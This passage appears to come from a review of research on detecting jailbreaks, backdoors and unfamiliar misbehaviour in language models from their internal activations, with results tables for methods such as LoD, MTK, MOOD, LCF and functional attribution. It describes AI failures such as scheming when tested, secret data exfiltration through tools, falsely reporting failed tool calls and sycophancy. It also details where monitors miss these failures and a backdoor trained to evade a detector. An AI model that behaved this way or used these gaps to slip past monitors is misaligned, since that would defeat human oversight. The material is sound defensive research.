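An autoencoder then learns from just 320 safe inputs to compress and rebuild the list of layer probabilities. Its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. The reasoning is that jailbreaks are mainly designed to change the model's final output, so the middle layers may still show signs of the harmful request.

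Liang and colleagues tested LoD on five jailbreak methods that it had not been trained on. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over the five attacks unless otherwise noted. SEED-Bench and MM-Vet2 are collections of harmless questions about images.

| Model | LoD, SEED-Bench as safe data | Best alternative, same data | LoD, MM-Vet2 as safe data | LoD, MM-Vet2, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.9999 | 0.8665 | 0.9798 | 0.9636 |
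| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.9999 | 0.9531 | 0.9820 | 0.9355 |
| CogVLM | 0.9999 | 0.9414 | 0.9677 | 0.8912 |

The near-perfect scores depend partly on the choice of safe questions. The safe and attacked inputs come from different collections, so the detector can benefit from any difference between them, even one unrelated to safety.

The choice matters even more for false alarms. Liang and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 90% of a third collection of safe questions would pass. The threshold for LLaVA was 0.075, but the average reconstruction error on MM-Vet2 was 0.107. The average also exceeded the threshold for the other two models. A detector with these thresholds might therefore flag many of the harmless questions in MM-Vet2, despite an AUROC of about 0.98.

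Harmless prompts that mention dangerous things are another source of false alarms. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, give the example of a request for instructions to make a bomb-shaped cake, and they list LoD among the detectors that do not handle such prompts well. Their own detector, MTK, compares each prompt with a fixed bank of benign and openly malicious prompts. At each layer, it records how highly the benign ones rank among the prompt's nearest neighbours. For example, if the five nearest prompts are all malicious, the closest benign one ranks sixth.

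Benign prompts tend to stay near other benign prompts across all layers. Jailbreaks tend to start near malicious prompts and move towards benign ones in later layers, as the model goes from recognising the request to answering it. MTK trains an outlier detector only on the rank sequences of benign prompts.

On Llama 2 7B, MTK caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts and only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming keywords. Its AUROC on the same model averaged 0.94 over ten kinds of attack. Compared with seven other defences, it had the best AUROC in 31 of 40 combinations of model and attack.

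### One-class and contrastive scores

LoD and MTK don't need jailbreak examples for training, but both use openly harmful prompts. A one-class score measures only how far an input is from safe data, while a contrastive score also uses known harmful examples, for instance by checking whether the input is closer to them than to safe ones.

Suppose the activations have only two dimensions. Safe prompts are centred on (0, 0) and known harmful ones on (4, 0), and both groups spread equally in every direction. The one-class score is then the distance from (0, 0), and the contrastive score depends only on the position along the line between the two centres.

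| Input | Position | One-class score | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless request in an unfamiliar language | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
| Harmful behaviour of an unfamiliar kind | (0, −5) | 5 | 0 |

The one-class score cannot separate the unfamiliar harmful behaviour from the unfamiliar language, and it ranks the jailbreak below both. The contrastive score flags the jailbreak but not the harmless request. It misses the harmful behaviour because that behaviour differs from safe data in a direction the known examples do not cover.

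Liang and colleagues removed each half of LoD in turn. Feeding the autoencoder raw activations instead of the classifiers' probabilities left a purely one-class detector, and the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48 on the three models, which is worse than guessing. Raw activations from all layers of such a model contain more than 100,000 values, and 320 examples are probably too few to show which matter. When they kept the classifiers and replaced the autoencoder with a simple cut-off for each layer, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.88. The harmful examples therefore contributed more than the one-class step, but LoD worked best with both.

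### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, May 2026) tests whether monitors catch kinds of misbehaviour that their developers did not foresee. The standard monitor is a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. Existing guard models have trained on so many safety examples that it is hard to find a failure that is new to them.

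Feng and colleagues got round this by training their own guard models on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven known kinds of failure. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution. In four of the seven test sets the prompts are unlike those in training:

- **Jailbreaks.**
- **Missing tools.** The assistant pretends that a software function exists, or that a failed call to one succeeded.
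- **Hidden tool use.** The assistant secretly takes an action, such as sending a user's data to a third party.
- **Insecure code.** The assistant answers programming questions with unsafe code.

In the other three, the prompts are familiar and only the assistant's response is unusual:

- **Scheming.** The assistant notes that someone may be testing it and hides a long-term malicious plan.
- **Extreme sycophancy.** The assistant flatters the user at the expense of the truth.
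- **Controlling.** The assistant tries to direct the user's life.

Another language model checked samples of the training data for these behaviours. It usually flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, and most of those were false positives.

They then added two detectors to the guard model. For the first, they fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and used its perplexity as the score. For the second, they fitted a single Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer activations on safe conversations and used the Mahalanobis distance. The combined score is

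S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_OOD(x),

where S_OOD is the score of either detector or a normalised average of both. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar failures caught, so the unfamiliar ones played no part in tuning. In every case they set the threshold to flag 1% of safe conversations of the familiar kind.

The table shows recall, the share of bad conversations caught, for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B.

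| Failure | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
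| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised the published average recall by about seven percentage points, but that average includes the familiar failures. On the seven unfamiliar sets alone, the gain was slightly larger, from 31.3% to 39.2%, but recall was lower than the published average.

The Mahalanobis score's largest absolute gains were on jailbreaks (18 percentage points) and scheming (11 points). Feng and colleagues emphasise relative gains, which were largest for insecure code and the two kinds of tool deception. They plotted another guard model's activations and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Conversations from the insecure-code and two tool-deception sets lay far from that line, as in the two-dimensional example. But the absolute gains on these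 three sets were tiny, and no method in the study, including several not in the table, caught as much as 20% of any of them with Gemma 2 9B.

The guard model caught none of the insecure code, while a monitor that flagged 1% of conversations at random would catch 1% of it. The guard model rated the insecure code as safer than some ordinary safe conversations. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with tools, where function calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so the guard model treats function calls in general as safe.

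Perplexity worked well for sycophancy, where flattering language makes many tokens improbable, but badly for tool deception, where a few wrong tokens in a long and otherwise predictable conversation barely change the average. It can miss a gibberish suffix for the same reason. Adding perplexity to the Mahalanobis score cut recall on hidden tool use from 8.5% to 2.2%.

The Mahalanobis score also depended on harmful examples, because fitting a Gaussian to safe data was useful only after the network had learned to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. The figures in the table use activations from the guard model, which was trained on both kinds of conversation. When Feng and colleagues used activations from the original language model instead, the published average was 39.4%, barely above the guard model's 38.8%.

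### False alarms on harmless novelty

The 1% false alarm rate applies only to familiar kinds of conversation. Feng and colleagues tested harmless but unfamiliar ones by translating 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model flagged none of them on its own, 10.9% with perplexity added, and 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score.

They then added 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian, and the rate fell to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This fix is easy once someone notices the problem, but until then a monitor with these settings would flag almost everything a Swahili speaker wrote. Real traffic contains many other kinds of harmless but unfamiliar input, and each may need its own examples.

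The gain in recall also varied with the threshold. The best combination of the guard model and an out-of-distribution detector beat the guard model alone by about two points at a false alarm rate of 0.5%, and by about twelve points at 2%.

Larger models did not solve the problem either. Among monitors built on Qwen2.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both detectors averaged 36.7%, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard model without them (36.0%). But with Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the average by only 0.4 points, which Feng and colleagues suspect is because they trained that model with unsuitable settings.

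A developer could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. They compared the result with the share caught by at least one of six separate models, each trained on one extra failure. For Gemma 2 2B, training on all six together raised recall on scheming from 36% to 70%, but lowered it on sycophancy from 50% to 43% and left it near zero on insecure code. More varied training data can help a great deal, but a developer can't tell in advance which unforeseen failures it will cover.

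### Models with planted quirks

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look fine. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in 2022. Researchers have few natural examples of such behaviour, so they deliberately introduce it into models.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained each of two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contains a name from one group, such as "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it contains a name from another, such as "Bob". In an addition task, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of every sum, so the answer to 12 + 14 becomes 36.

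An earlier version of the task used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by recognising the name. In the later version, detectors were fitted to easy questions with four Alice-type names, then tested on hard questions with twelve new Alice-type and twelve new Bob-type names. Adding names made the anomalies harder to detect on most tasks.

The results varied widely. The table gives the AUROC on four of the ten tasks, averaged over the detectors.

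| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic for both models, but none worked on every task. Some of the poor results for Llama come from tasks on which it never properly learned the quirk, so there was little to detect. But the detectors also performed at about chance on populations and sentiment, where Llama did learn to behave differently.

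Most of the detectors made the same mistakes. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROCs correlated at 0.97 with those of a nearest-neighbour method on the same activations. Combining several detectors of this kind would therefore add little.

On Llama's addition task, the density from a normalizing flow separated the two behaviours no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.475 averaged over layers. The Mahalanobis distance computed from the flow's output reached 0.994, so the flow had kept the information that separates them even though its density did not reflect it. DAAIN, the street-scene detector, showed the same pattern.

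Johnston and colleagues also trained a contrastive probe to separate common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral it averaged 0.642, compared with 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance. Training on harmful or mistaken examples helps only if they resemble what the detector has to find, and the faulty rules apparently did not resemble misconceptions.

On Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on questions where both characters give the same answer (0.828) than on those where they differ (0.790). It was detecting which character the model was imitating, whether or not the answer was wrong. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to do this, but it means an alarm does not imply that the answer is wrong.

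### Fingerprints across layers

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, look at how activations change between layers. Let h_ℓ be the activations of layer ℓ at the last token of the prompt. Their method, LCF, computes

δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ‖,

where μ_ℓ and σ_ℓ hold the mean and standard deviation of each entry of δ_ℓ on clean prompts. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 activations per layer, so a clean prompt typically scores about √4096 = 64. If a trigger moves just 41 of those entries by ten standard deviations, the score rises to about 91.

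LCF puts the scores of all layers on a common scale and combines them into one Mahalanobis distance. Calibration needs only 200 clean examples, and the threshold is set for a target false alarm rate of 10%. The check runs before the model generates its first token and adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

Min and colleagues planted seven kinds of backdoor in each of four models, with two target behaviours for each. The table shows the average share of triggered prompts that got past LCF.

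| Model | Triggered prompts missed, all cases | Without the excluded case | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | none excluded | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9% | none excluded | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

They excluded one backdoor on each of two models because the backdoored models misbehaved even on clean prompts, leaving LCF no normal behaviour to calibrate on. About 77% of triggered prompts got through in both cases. The exclusion is reasonable because an operator would probably notice such a model, but it shows that LCF assumes the model behaves well during calibration.

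LCF also caught all the prompt injections that used ordinary text and between 92% and 100% of jailbreaks that tell the model to play an unrestricted character. It caught between 65.5% and 99% of GCG attacks, depending on the model. Injected code was hard to detect when the task itself involved code, and LCF caught 43% of those injections on Llama 3.

Part of the success on jailbreaks may come from their subject matter. When Min and colleagues tested plain harmful requests with no jailbreak, LCF flagged 27% of them on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2.5 14B. Flagging such requests is useful, but on Qwen a high detection rate for jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that LCF recognises the jailbreak itself.

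False alarms are a bigger obstacle. Their rate was above the 10% target for every threat and reached 22% in the jailbreak tests. At 15%, an assistant would refuse about one ordinary request in seven. The same method covers all three threats, but the 200 clean examples must match the task, since calibration on general instructions did not carry over to email or code.

LLMScan is a supervised detector trained on labelled examples of each attack on each model. In the jailbreak comparison, it had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on three of the four models. Its average lead over LCF was 0.16 on Llama 3 and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B, but it needed 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt. Training on examples of an attack improved detection of that attack, as it did with images, but only slightly on the larger model, Qwen2.5 14B.

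### Testing which examples explain an output

Attackers who know that a detector relies on activations can often make harmful inputs look normal to it. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore use the model's weights instead. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the model's loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted ones. Because the new input has no known correct answer, they measure its loss against the model's own original output.

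If two inputs depend on the same internal process, their losses should rise and fall together as the model's weights change. Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1 under four versions of the weights. A new input with losses of 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input and looks normal. One with losses of 2.3, 2.1, 2.1 and 2.3 has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous. Each new input's score is its average correlation with all the trusted inputs.

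For small changes, the covariance between the losses of inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted data curves, and β and γ are settings of the sampling procedure. A planted behaviour has to leave normal performance intact. Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore rely mostly on changes to the weights that hardly affect the trusted loss. Its gradients then have little in common with those of normal inputs, and the covariance is small.

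This was checked on a network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared size of the gradients on clean images, and 1,605 on triggered images. The theory predicts detection when a certain ratio exceeds 1, and here it was only 1.15. Nobody has checked the assumption on a large model.

The detection results on language models are nevertheless very strong. The next table gives AUROCs for functional attribution and three methods that use activations. Mahalanobis++ is Mahalanobis distance with normalised features, and TED compares an input's nearest neighbours at different layers.

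| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B, late in training | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B, late in training | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
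| Fixed phrase, trained to hide from a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The activation methods did well when the trigger was a fixed phrase that the model had learned thoroughly. They did much worse when the model had to infer the user's job from a short biography, because nothing in the text was unusual in itself. Functional attribution did well on both. Keenan and colleagues trained the model in the last row to evade a different detector, which makes the perfect score there less surprising. They also excluded inputs on which the model did not behave as intended, so the figures cover only backdoors that worked.

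On a quirky arithmetic task, their method separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This does not settle the mixed results of Johnston and colleagues, because the test used only the two original names and questions of the same difficulty as in training, and it scored all the test inputs together instead of one at a time. The simpler detectors also already did well on arithmetic tasks.

The main drawback of functional attribution is that it is slow. On a single high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running an activation monitor first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. If the monitor flagged 15% of inputs, the average delay would be about two seconds on the smaller model and four on the larger. But an attack that the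 monitor missed would never reach functional attribution, so the monitor would still need a threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack.
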